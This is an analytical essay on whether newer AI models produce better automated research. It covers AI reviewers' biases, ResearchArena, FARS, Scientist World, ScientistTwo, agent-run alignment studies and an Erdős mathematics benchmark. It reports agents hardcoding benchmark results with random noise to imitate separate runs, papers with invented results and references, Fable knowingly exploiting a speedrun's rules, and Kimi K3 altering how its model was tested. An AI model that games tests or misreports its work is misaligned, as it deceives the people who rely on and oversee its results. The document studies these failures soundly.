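Most of the evidence that papers improve with newer models consists of scores that one AI system gave to another's work. If those scores measure quality, the release-date experiment shows that AI research has improved. But newer models may also write more smoothly, and a reviewer that rewards smooth writing could give them higher scores even if the research stayed as weak as before.

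### Testing the Automated Reviewer

Yamada and colleagues, who built The AI Scientist, first checked whether the Automated Reviewer, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, could predict real conference decisions. They tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and also on papers from 2025 because o4-mini's training data might have included the older decisions.

Their main measure was balanced accuracy:

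balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because conferences reject most submissions. On the older papers, a program that rejected everything would be right 65% of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer. The program's balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would get every accepted paper wrong.

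| | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 17% | 17% | 52% |

The Automated Reviewer matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, but it accepted about half of the papers that deserved rejection by this standard, whereas human reviewers rejected about half of those that deserved acceptance. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62%, and more than half of those would be papers the conference had rejected.

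The comparison with people is also inexact, as the team acknowledges. The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. The Automated Reviewer was tested on ICLR papers from other years and had no limit on how many it could accept. Because the committees often disagreed, no person or program could have matched their decisions perfectly. A balanced accuracy of 66% may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

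A more serious limitation is that the validation used papers written by people, whereas the release-date experiment used the Automated Reviewer to score AI-generated papers, which can contain invented results in otherwise professional prose. Most of those papers also scored well below the borderline for conference acceptance. A reviewer that is poor at separating good papers from very good ones might still recognise which of two bad papers is worse, but the validation didn't test that.

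### What happened when reviewers saw the files

ResearchArena, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University, tested AI reviewers on 117 AI-generated papers. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. The scaffold was minimal, with short guidelines for each stage, and a paper cost about $9.

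SAR, which reads only the manuscript, scored all 117 papers and 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.34 for the rejected human papers and 5.59 for the accepted ones. On this evidence, a general-purpose coding agent was already writing papers as good as a typical conference submission.

The three agents then reviewed every paper themselves, this time with access to the code, logs and result files. Two of the human researchers also inspected each paper and its files.

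| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score from reviewers who saw the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference, although human reviewers have since rated papers by another system, ScientistTwo, about as highly as accepted ones. Some failures were blatant. One Kimi Code program had the benchmark results written into it in advance and added random variation to imitate separate runs. Another Kimi Code paper, on privacy in compressed models, got 5.30 from SAR and zero from each of the three agents with access to its files.

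The fall in average scores is weaker evidence than these cases, because both the reviewers and their information changed. The agents differed greatly in severity. Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69, so a panel of only Kimi Code reviewers would have raised the average.

The choice of reviewers also affected the ranking. Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points on SAR, but by only 0.09 when the agents saw the files. The lead shrank only because Codex rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's. The other two agents, which saw the same files, put Claude Code ahead by about 0.55 on average. Codex may have favoured its own kind of paper, or it may have been stricter about Claude Code's mismatched results.

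Comparing topics gives clearer evidence that SAR rewards appearances. Codex's papers on topics that needed a graphics processor, such as computer vision, scored 0.61 points higher on SAR than its other papers. When the files were available, this difference disappeared. Kimi Code's papers on those topics went from scoring 0.20 points higher than its other papers to 0.50 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, with more figures and familiar comparisons, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

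The researchers also tested whether better hardware would help. Codex redid its research on the eight topics that needed a graphics processor, using eight Nvidia H100s instead of one older A6000, with a matched budget. The average score from reviewers with access to the files fell from 4.50 to 4.26, so Codex's main problem was probably the design of its experiments. Faster hardware might still help other agents. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, so it had little use for the extra computing power.

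ResearchArena's inspectors didn't check the code and logs behind the 200 human papers, some of which probably contain mismatches too. The agents' failure rates are alarming in themselves, but we can't tell from them exactly how far the agents are behind people.

### Could SAR detect an improvement?

Suppose a new model improved AI-generated papers from the level of rejected ICLR submissions to that of accepted ones. This would be a major advance, but the average SAR score would rise by only 0.25 points. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

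The number of papers needed from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With a δ of 0.25, the formula gives about 114 papers per model. ResearchArena had 39 papers per agent, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the difference between two agents. The release-date experiment used a different reviewer, but it had only three or six papers per model.

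Zhang and colleagues note that human reviewers' scores for the same ICLR papers differed by 1.52 points, six times as much as SAR's. The comparison makes SAR look worse than it is, because the conference used the human scores to help decide which papers to accept. In a fairer test, new reviewers would score the papers without knowing which ones were accepted.

Zhang and colleagues also judged SAR by its written recommendations, reading each review and noting whether it favoured acceptance. SAR favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62%, close to the Automated Reviewer's 66% on papers from the same year. SAR gave Claude Code's papers a higher average score than the rejected human papers but favoured accepting only 41% of them, so its scores and recommendations ranked the two groups in opposite orders.

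SAR is more useful at the bottom of the scale. It scored Kimi Code 1.2 points below Claude Code, and the reviewers who saw the files also judged Kimi Code's papers the worst. An AI reviewer has a reasonable chance of detecting an improvement from very poor to passable papers, like the one in the *Nature* article. As papers approach the human standard, the scores could level off even if the research keeps improving.

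### Expert reviews of FARS

Human experts have reviewed papers written by FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which was built by the company Analemma. The system ran in public for 417 hours and produced 166 papers on AI, at a cost of about $1,120 each. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 282 reviews of 140 of these papers by 55 volunteers, who could inspect the code and logs.

The reviewers used ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and were instructed not to mark down a paper for being short. The average rating was 3.17, and nobody gave more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two averaged 6.

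SAR gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, almost two points higher than the experts did. Yet only 1.8% of the papers scored 6 or higher on SAR, compared with 11.4% under human review. SAR gave most of the papers similar scores, as it did with the ICLR papers, where this made accepted and rejected papers hard to tell apart.

When two or three experts rated the same paper, their highest and lowest ratings differed by 2.0 points on average. Shuffling the same ratings among the papers at random would have produced a difference of about 2.3 points, so a single expert's rating is weak evidence about a particular paper. The average of all 282 reviews is much more reliable, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, because individual disagreements largely cancel out.

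Reviewers reported using a language model in three quarters of these human reviews, mostly to polish the text or summarise the paper. The reviewers were also volunteers who chose which papers to review, so their ratings are not a substitute for those of an independent conference committee.

Tang and colleagues then used SAR to compare FARS with earlier systems. The 71 papers by the original AI Scientist, all written with Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 2.29. Three papers by the template-free version averaged 2.40. Two more recent systems, ScientistOne and DeepScientist, averaged 4.00 and 4.13, although DeepScientist had only three papers in the comparison.

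Newer systems generally scored higher, which is consistent with the *Nature* claim. But the systems differed in their scaffolds, topics and budgets as well as their models, and each team had its own rules for choosing which papers to release. A higher score for FARS could come from any of these differences.

### Do AI reviewers agree with one another?

If several AI reviewers ranked papers in the same order, we could be more confident that their scores reflected real differences between the papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, 2026) tested this with 15 research proposals from FARS. They ran four other systems on the proposals: both versions of The AI Scientist, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper, all using GPT-4o. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the resulting 60 papers and the 15 original FARS papers from 1 to 5.

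All three reviewers ranked the FARS papers highest on average. Gemini and Claude put the 75 papers in very similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-5.4's correlation with either of them was only about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the agreement between Gemini and Claude as support for automated review.

Most of that agreement comes from an easy judgment, that the 15 FARS papers were better than the other 60. Gemini and Claude gave nearly all of the other 60 the lowest possible score, and most of the FARS papers a 2 or a 3. Among the FARS papers, they hardly agreed on which were best, with a rank correlation of only about 0.17 between their published scores.

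The comparison also favored FARS, which had written the proposals itself and had access to 160 graphics processors. For the two versions of The AI Scientist, a language model merged three separate papers into one before review, which probably made the result less coherent. The four other systems all used the same base model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a newer model would have improved them.

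AI reviewers differ even more in how generous they are. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models reviewed the same 150 papers. Two Claude models recommended at least a weak accept for 7% to 17% of the papers, while the other four did so for 80% to 99%. Rank correlations between the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The AI Scientist's makers report that recent papers come close to the workshop borderline, but that result depends heavily on how severe a reviewer o4-mini is.

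Two results suggest that automated reviews contain some information about research quality. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared pairs of stronger and weaker ICLR and NeurIPS papers, on the assumption that weaker papers should attract more criticism. AI reviewers detected the difference in quality without being trained to predict acceptance. Lange and colleagues also found a moderate correlation between review scores and measured performance.

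### Random error and bias

An unreliable reviewer can still reveal a real trend. Suppose that the score of a paper depends on four things:

score = *a* + *bQ* + *cF* + *e*

*Q* is the quality of the research, and *F* is how fluently and persuasively the paper presents it. The reviewer's general leniency is *a*, while *b* and *c* measure how strongly the reviewer responds to quality and presentation. The last term, *e*, is random error. If the same reviewer scores papers from an old model and a new one, the expected change in the average is:

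change in score = *b* × (change in *Q*) + *c* × (change in *F*)

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of twelve AI models rated papers higher than human reviewers did. This leniency is a problem for judging whether a paper is good enough to publish, but it can't produce an upward trend from one model generation to the next, because it raises both generations' average scores equally.

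Random error also averages out, though it scatters the points on the graph and makes a real trend harder to see. A few lucky scores could create a false trend in a small experiment, but this becomes less likely as the number of independent papers grows. If *b* is small, as it seems to be for SAR near the conference threshold, the scores will understate an improvement in quality. Most complaints about AI reviewers therefore don't undermine the *Nature* trend, and if some of them are right, the true improvement could be larger.

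Better presentation can raise a paper's review score even if the research is no better. Suppose the score rises by half a point for each one-point gain in quality, and by the same amount for each one-point gain in fluency. A two-point gain in either then raises the score by one point, and we can't tell from the scores alone which one improved. Bias can create a false trend only if the reviewer rewards something other than good research and newer models supply more of it.

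### Do newer models benefit from such a bias?

There is good evidence that AI reviewers reward presentation. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had a model rewrite each one without running any new experiments. They gave the model an AI reviewer's criticisms and told it to aim for a higher score. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10 across four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

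Most of the changes were stylistic, with more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A human reader might also prefer a clearer paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, caution that a higher score for the same content shows that a reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but not whether the score rose because of clearer writing or manipulation.

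Claims of novelty may have a similar effect. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. It compared ChatGPT's scores for abstracts with and without any of 282 phrases that signal novelty, such as "the first attempt". ChatGPT saw only the titles and abstracts, so it could hardly check whether the claims were true.

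Abstracts with such a phrase scored about 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale. The difference was greatest for originality. In health and the life sciences, for example, it was 0.116 points for originality and 0.002 for rigour. This could be because researchers tend to describe original work as original. The assessment's organisers had deleted the experts' scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall could compare ChatGPT's scores only with each department's average.

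Experiments give stronger evidence that the wording itself matters. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study in which models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher and the cautious versions lower. An automated research system could therefore seem more original simply by making bolder claims, so a manuscript's score would do little to resolve the doubts about research judgement.

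The evidence that newer models benefit more is much weaker. In the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.4 raised scores more effectively than GPT-5.1, its predecessor by about four months. A difference like this could make scores rise from one generation to the next even if the research didn't improve. But the comparison covers only two models, and both were rewriting to raise a score. It doesn't show how much the ordinary writing of successive models affects a reviewer, or that the effect keeps growing.

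A gain of 0.45 points from presentation could explain part of the rise in scores in the *Nature* article, but probably not all of it. The expected rise over a single model generation is smaller, so presentation could account for most of it.

The Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so it might also favour papers by other OpenAI models. When GPT models rewrote papers, GPT reviewers tended to raise the scores more than Claude did. However, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that favouritism within a family of models was uneven. For instance, when GPT-5.4 judged the accuracy of reviews by GPT-5.2, it did better than usual on some criteria and worse on others. In the later comparison by Lange and colleagues, o4-mini's scores rose more clearly for successive Claude models than for GPT models, which is hard to explain by favouritism.

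The rise in review scores in the release-date experiment is hard to interpret because it is unclear which model did what. Better prose could have contributed to the rise if each of the eleven models wrote its own manuscripts. If they supplied only the code and the same model wrote every manuscript, differences in prose could hardly explain the rise, and it would be stronger evidence that the experiments had improved.

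An experiment could test whether review scores measure the quality of research by having one model rewrite every manuscript in the same style before review. Researchers would also need to check each manuscript against its files, because a uniform style would not expose invented results. ResearchArena compared three rival agents, but running the same checks on successive Claude or GPT models could show whether mismatches become rarer as review scores rise.

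## Do newer models do better when experiments decide?

If newer models also do better when a program runs their methods and measures the results, the better reviews their work receives are more likely to reflect better research. The ideal test would give an old model and its successor the same problems in the same scaffold and repeat each attempt many times. Scientist World comes closest. Two other large projects from 2026, ScientistTwo and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, show what current models can achieve when they have a measured score to improve.

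### From a paper to a task

In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (2026), Lu, Konan and Liu describe Scientist World, which they built at Princeton University. AI agents produced its 1,000 tasks without human review. GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models took turns on each paper over nine rounds, so that one model could catch another's mistakes.

In the first three rounds, agents write code for the paper's method and run it until the results support the paper's central claim. In the next three, they turn the reproduction into a problem for others to solve, with a list of metrics and rules about what a solution may change. They also divide the evaluation into a visible half and a hidden half. In the seventh round, agents make the task run on any machine, and in the last two they look for errors. An agent that finds a fault can send the work back to an earlier round, which happened with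 37% of the papers.

One task comes from a paper on training image classifiers without normalisation, a standard step that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range. The original authors trained large models for 300 passes through the data. The agents scaled this down to a small model and 50 kinds of image. In the final check, one agent noticed that the scoring program loaded the reproduced model. This would have given away the human solution, so the agent rewrote the program.

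AI systems can attempt a finished task in two ways. In improve mode, they start from the reproduced human method. In innovate mode, they receive only the problem, the data and the visible half of the evaluation, and must design their own method.

### A worked example of the score

The FNI compares a system's gains over the human method with those of a fixed group of reference models. Suppose a task has two metrics that the agents that built the task consider equally important: accuracy, measured in percent, and calibration error, measured as a fraction. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a program is and how often it is right.

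| | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reference model B | 3 | 0.03 |
| Reference model C | 4 | 0.04 |
| New model | 4 | −0.01 |

The reference models' gains have a standard deviation of 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for calibration error. Dividing by these puts the new model 4 units ahead of the human method on accuracy and 1 unit behind on calibration. Lu, Konan and Liu then give more weight to metrics on which the reference models differ widely, which makes the weights 0.69 and 0.31. The reference models score 2, 3 and 4 before the final scaling, so the constant *b* is their average, 3:

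FNI = 100 × (0.69 × 4 − 0.31 × 1) / 3 ≈ 82

The new model equals the best reference model on accuracy, but its poor calibration leaves it below the group's average of 100.

The weighting compares the standard deviations in their original units, so the choice of units can change the score. If the agents had recorded calibration error in percentage points, both standard deviations would be 1, both weights would be 0.5, and the new model's FNI would be 50, even though no result had changed. The same weights apply to every model on a task, so no developer gets special treatment, but a ranking could depend partly on whether an agent recorded an error as 0.03 or 3%.

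### How strong was the human method?

On the hidden half of the evaluation, AI systems beat the reproduced human method in 84% of attempts in improve mode and 74% in innovate mode. Only 8% of attempts in improve mode and 5% in innovate mode gained on the visible half and then lost on the hidden half, so most of the gains were not just luck on the visible tests.

The 74% is more impressive because a system in innovate mode starts with an empty folder, while a system in improve mode starts with a working method and wins with even the smallest gain.

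Lu, Konan and Liu conclude that AI can surpass "the human researchers" 74% of the time, but the human methods were weaker competition than that suggests. The normalisation paper's method was designed for large models, and nobody asked its designers to adapt it to a small one. An AI system could spend up to 30 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) fitting its own method to the reduced task, and ran an average of 25 experiments per attempt. The agents that built the task, including the human method, had typically used 0.4 GPU-hours.

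The reproduction could also fall well short of the original. For metrics between 0 and 1, the automatic check allows a difference of up to 0.3, so a method with a published accuracy of 85% could pass with 56%. Other agents also compare the numbers and require a reason for large differences. Lu, Konan and Liu report that 99% of the reproductions were within their margin, but AI agents made that judgement too. A fairer comparison would give a human expert the same reduced task and the same 30 GPU-hours.

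None of this matters much for comparing an old model with a new one, since both face the same weakened opponent.

### Successive models on the same tasks

Running every model on all 1,000 tasks would cost too much, so Lu, Konan and Liu chose ten tasks that need little computing. They tested 16 models from seven developers, including four GPT models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, four Claude models from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1, and two each from the GLM, Kimi and MiniMax series.

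OpenAI's models ran in Codex and all the others in Claude Code. Lu, Konan and Liu acknowledge that comparisons between GPT and Claude therefore reflect differences in the scaffold as well as the model. Comparisons within a model family avoid most of this problem, so they are the most useful part of the experiment for judging successive generations.

In innovate mode, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 took the top two places, ahead of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM 5.2 came third, ahead of its predecessor GLM 5.1 and of every GPT model, including GPT-6 Astra. In improve mode, however, Fable 5 came first and beat its own successor. The newer model therefore won some of these comparisons and lost at least one. (Fable 5 also beat both Opus models in improve mode, but Anthropic has gone on releasing Opus models alongside Fable, so this is not a simple case of a new version replacing an old one.)

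Lu, Konan and Liu single out only these leaders in their discussion, and the ranks don't settle the order within the GPT, Kimi and MiniMax families. They also found that a model's rank in one mode was only loosely related to its rank in the other. That could be because a developer can improve one ability without the other, or because the ranks vary by chance.

Chance could easily account for a lot. Each model made one attempt per task in each mode, and by Lu, Konan and Liu's account, the reference models' scores on a single task typically spread by about 100 FNI points. If all of that spread were luck, the standard error of the difference between two models over ten tasks would be:

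√(2 × 100² / 10) ≈ 45 points

The 95% margin of error would be about 88 points, nearly as large as the reference group's average score. The true margin is probably smaller, because some of the spread must come from real differences between the models. Still, Fable 5.1 could be considerably better than Fable 5 at improving methods and lose on these ten tasks. On the same assumption, about 120 tasks would reduce the margin to 25 points, and Scientist World already has more than enough tasks for that.

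Using tasks with short experiments could also hide progress. When an experiment takes a few minutes, a model can try one idea after another, and careful planning helps little. If newer models have become better at deciding which large experiment to run, as Sherburn's comparison of models and experts suggests, these tasks would reveal little of that improvement.

A smaller test showed a clearer difference between models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the record time for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Each model could use 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable found a way to train on reduced images and cut the time to 1.828 seconds.

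Some of Fable's speed-up also came from exploiting the rules in ways that defeated their purpose, sometimes knowingly. People had to inspect its solution to separate the real speed-up from the rest. A more capable model may be better at finding both real improvements and exploits, so a score can exaggerate progress unless somebody inspects the winning program. Kimi K3 had done something similar in The Agentic Scientist when it changed how the trained model took its test.

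### Effort and ideas

Lu, Konan and Liu found that neither computing hours nor the number of turns an agent took explained more than 2% of the variation in scores across attempts. They conclude that the leading models make better use of the same resources.

This seems to contradict the *Nature* article, in which The AI Scientist wrote better papers when it had a larger search budget. But the makers of The AI Scientist set its budgets, whereas the agents in Scientist World decided when to stop. An agent that finds a good method early may finish quickly, while a struggling one may continue until it reaches the limit. More computing could then help every agent and still appear unrelated to the scores. Running the same model with several different limits would test this.

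Lu, Konan and Liu also asked an AI judge to rate each attempt for creativity, engineering, rigour, significance and depth without seeing its score. The ratings and the scores had a correlation of 0.89, which they take as evidence that better research scores higher. The correlation is less informative than it sounds because the judge was partly rating the same outcome that the score measures. "Significance" meant how far the attempt had moved the metric, and an idea had to have worked to count as creative.

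Lu, Konan and Liu got better evidence about ideas by training Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model with eight billion parameters, to propose them. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from earlier attempts. It then learned through a version of GRPO from 1,500 ideas whose results were already known.

The small model couldn't carry out a whole project, so GPT-5.6 Sol implemented every idea, with instructions to follow it faithfully. The researchers took one idea from each version of the model for each of ten papers that weren't used in training.

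| FNI over ten papers | Before training | After imitation | After learning from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 41.2 | 83.9 | 106.3 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 62.8 | 89.9 |

The ideas improved at both stages. Imitation accounted for about two thirds of the gain in the median but less than a third of the gain in the mean. This difference is unsurprising with ten results, and it makes each stage's contribution uncertain.

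The untrained model's ideas already beat the human method in a typical case, probably largely because GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong programmer and can get a fair result out of a mediocre idea. The thirty runs did not include GPT-5.6 Sol's own ideas, so it is unclear whether the trained model thought of anything that GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, couldn't have.

Even so, this is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach research judgement. When Si and colleagues tried something similar, only the average idea improved, while here the spread of the results grew as well. But with one idea per paper, we can't tell whether the model still proposed a wide variety of ideas, or whether its best idea out of many would have been any better.

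The experiment also suggests that quality doesn't depend only on release date, since an old, small model improved substantially after learning from research records, many made by much stronger models. If developers train their leading models on such records, the next generation could improve faster than the trend in the *Nature* article implies. A group with an older model could also catch up in the quality of its ideas without waiting for a newer model.

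### ScientistTwo

Scientist World puts many models through the same short tasks, while ScientistTwo, a system mainly from Google Cloud AI Research, puts a great deal of effort into each problem. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences.

The system lists the weaknesses of the human method, proposes ideas to address them and ranks these by novelty. It tests the most novel ideas on a small part of the benchmark, then runs the promising ones on all of it. In later rounds, it builds on earlier results but also tries some untested ideas, so that it doesn't only try variations of its first success. It then runs ablations, writes a paper and submits it to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. Another agent runs extra experiments to answer the reviewer's criticisms.

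ScientistTwo improved on the human method for 86 of the 107 problems. The median gain was 7.7% and the mean was 25.2%, so very large gains on a minority of problems must have pulled up the mean. Both figures exclude the 21 failures. Counting those as zero would reduce the mean to about 20%.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on the measure used. If a method's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, that is a gain of about 1% in accuracy but a 50% reduction in the error rate, from 2% to 1%. FNI was designed to avoid this problem. The system also tries several ideas on the full benchmark and keeps the best, which favours lucky results as well as good ones.

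One of the problems was unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular information without damaging its other knowledge. ScientistTwo's first successful method raised the overall score from 0.705 to 0.897. An agent that judges whether a paper is good enough for a conference decided it was not, and a further revision raised the score to 0.916. The human method still did much better on one of the six measures, scoring 0.004 against the new method's 0.071, where lower is better, so whether the new method is an improvement depends on what a user needs.

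A measured gain also doesn't show how original a method is. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that edits existing code to raise a single metric. On 33 problems from NeurIPS, ScientistTwo had the larger median gain, 7.0% to 3.7%. On four from ICLR, AutoSOTA did better, 5.0% to 2.2%, although its edits there were only a few lines long and added no new algorithmic component. Four problems are too few to rank the systems, but they show that tuning existing code can score higher than inventing a new method when only the metric is judged.

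Nam and colleagues checked the papers against their files with an audit from *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an earlier research system. They ran it on ScientistTwo with and without the agents that repair such faults:

| Audit of ScientistTwo's papers | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose results could be reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers that broke the task's rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
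| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose code matched the described method | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

This strongly supports the view that orchestration matters. Without the repair agents, about a fifth of the papers described a method that differed from the code, even though the reported numbers were genuine. The scaffold removed these mismatches without a new generation of models. But the repair agents look for the same kinds of fault as the audit, so a perfect audit result doesn't rule out other errors.

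By comparison, *ScientistOne* found that the template-free AI Scientist's results could be reproduced in only 5 of 12 papers, and that its code matched the described method in 5 of 15. The difference is large, but the two systems differ in their tasks and scaffolds as well as their models.

The review stage shows why experiments are a useful check on reviewers' opinions. After a second round of criticism and revision, the average score from ScholarPeer, the system's own reviewer, rose from 6.9 to 7.6, but the score from SAR, which had no part in the revisions, fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The revisions probably tailored the papers to ScholarPeer rather than making them better.

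ScientistTwo used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 for its main experiments. Its success rate shows what that pair of models can do in an elaborate scaffold, but not how much a newer pair would add. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts its running time at two to three days per problem and its cost at about $3,800, roughly 250 times the $15 that a paper by the first AI Scientist cost in 2024. Part of the progress between the two systems probably comes from the extra computing.

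### Agents that test against people who guess

The most direct comparison with human ideas comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study in which AI agents reduced deception and other bad behaviour in small models. An agent proposes a training method and data, trains the model, measures the result on several benchmarks and tries again. It also has to preserve most of the model's general ability, because otherwise it could eliminate deception by training the model to refuse every request.

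The 28 researchers whose ideas the agents beat had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's behaviour and the safety target, while the human researchers closed 20%.

However, the researchers proposed their methods only once, while the agents could revise theirs after seeing the results. The gap therefore reflects both the quality of the ideas and the benefit of testing them. A fair comparison of ideas alone would use the agents' first proposals. To compare research ability fairly, a study would have to let the researchers run experiments for as long as the agents did.

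In the study, agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas than when they started from their own. Either the human ideas were no better as starting points, or the agents tested so many variations over a long search that the starting point no longer affected the result.

The gains also held up in several tests that the agents could not practise on. The best methods worked on a benchmark that the researchers had withheld, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents therefore probably had not just learned to pass particular tests, but the original models were small, and even the larger ones were far smaller than the leading models.

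Testing on this scale has become cheap. In an earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents worked in parallel to train a model without the correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, their best method closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on those labels. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

### Who chooses the question?

Scientist World, ScientistTwo and the alignment study all gave the AI system a goal and a way to measure progress towards it. Lu, Konan and Liu rated how much freedom each of their tasks leaves, and the ratings ranged from a prescribed approach to a completely open one. But even the most open task has a fixed definition of success. None of the three projects tests whether a newer model is better at finding a question worth asking.

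Two projects that used Claude Opus 4.8 show the difference this makes. Nine human reviewers rated a sample of ScientistTwo's papers as comparable to accepted papers, while experts rejected both papers from the six-day trial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that ScientistTwo's tasks came with datasets and executable metrics, while the six-day trial had neither. ScientistTwo also had a second model and a far more elaborate scaffold, so the metrics are only part of the explanation.

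A metric can also measure the wrong thing, and a hidden test can't help if it measures the wrong thing too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that most systems that run without human involvement optimise an internal measure, and it lists as an open problem how to tell when that measure stops tracking scientific validity.

Many important problems have no such metric. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes many tasks where people struggle to tell good work from bad. AI agents could then produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. For this kind of work, a newer model's success at reducing measured deception is weak evidence that its other conclusions are sound. Evaluators have to rely on expert opinion instead,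 and by that measure TASTE found no clear progress between generations.

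## What mathematics and cryptography show about successive models

A mathematical proof leaves less room for doubt than a measured gain in an experiment, because Lean can check every step.

Mathematics is also where AI results have progressed most clearly from modest to major. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough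 amid swirl of controversy* noted that only one of the seven had been solved before.

But these systems worked on different problems, so comparing them can't show how much a new model adds.

### The same problems for every model

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a list of them. The number solved has become an informal but misleading measure of AI progress. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old solutions in the literature. The problems also vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder, and many of the easier ones had received little serious study. New solutions followed, and by May 2026 an agent that checked its steps in Lean had solved nine open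 Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that such demonstrations "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities". They built a benchmark from 68 problems that Bloom selected as important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Every model uses the same scaffold and an offline library of mathematics papers, and gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

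Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on September 1:

| Model | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |

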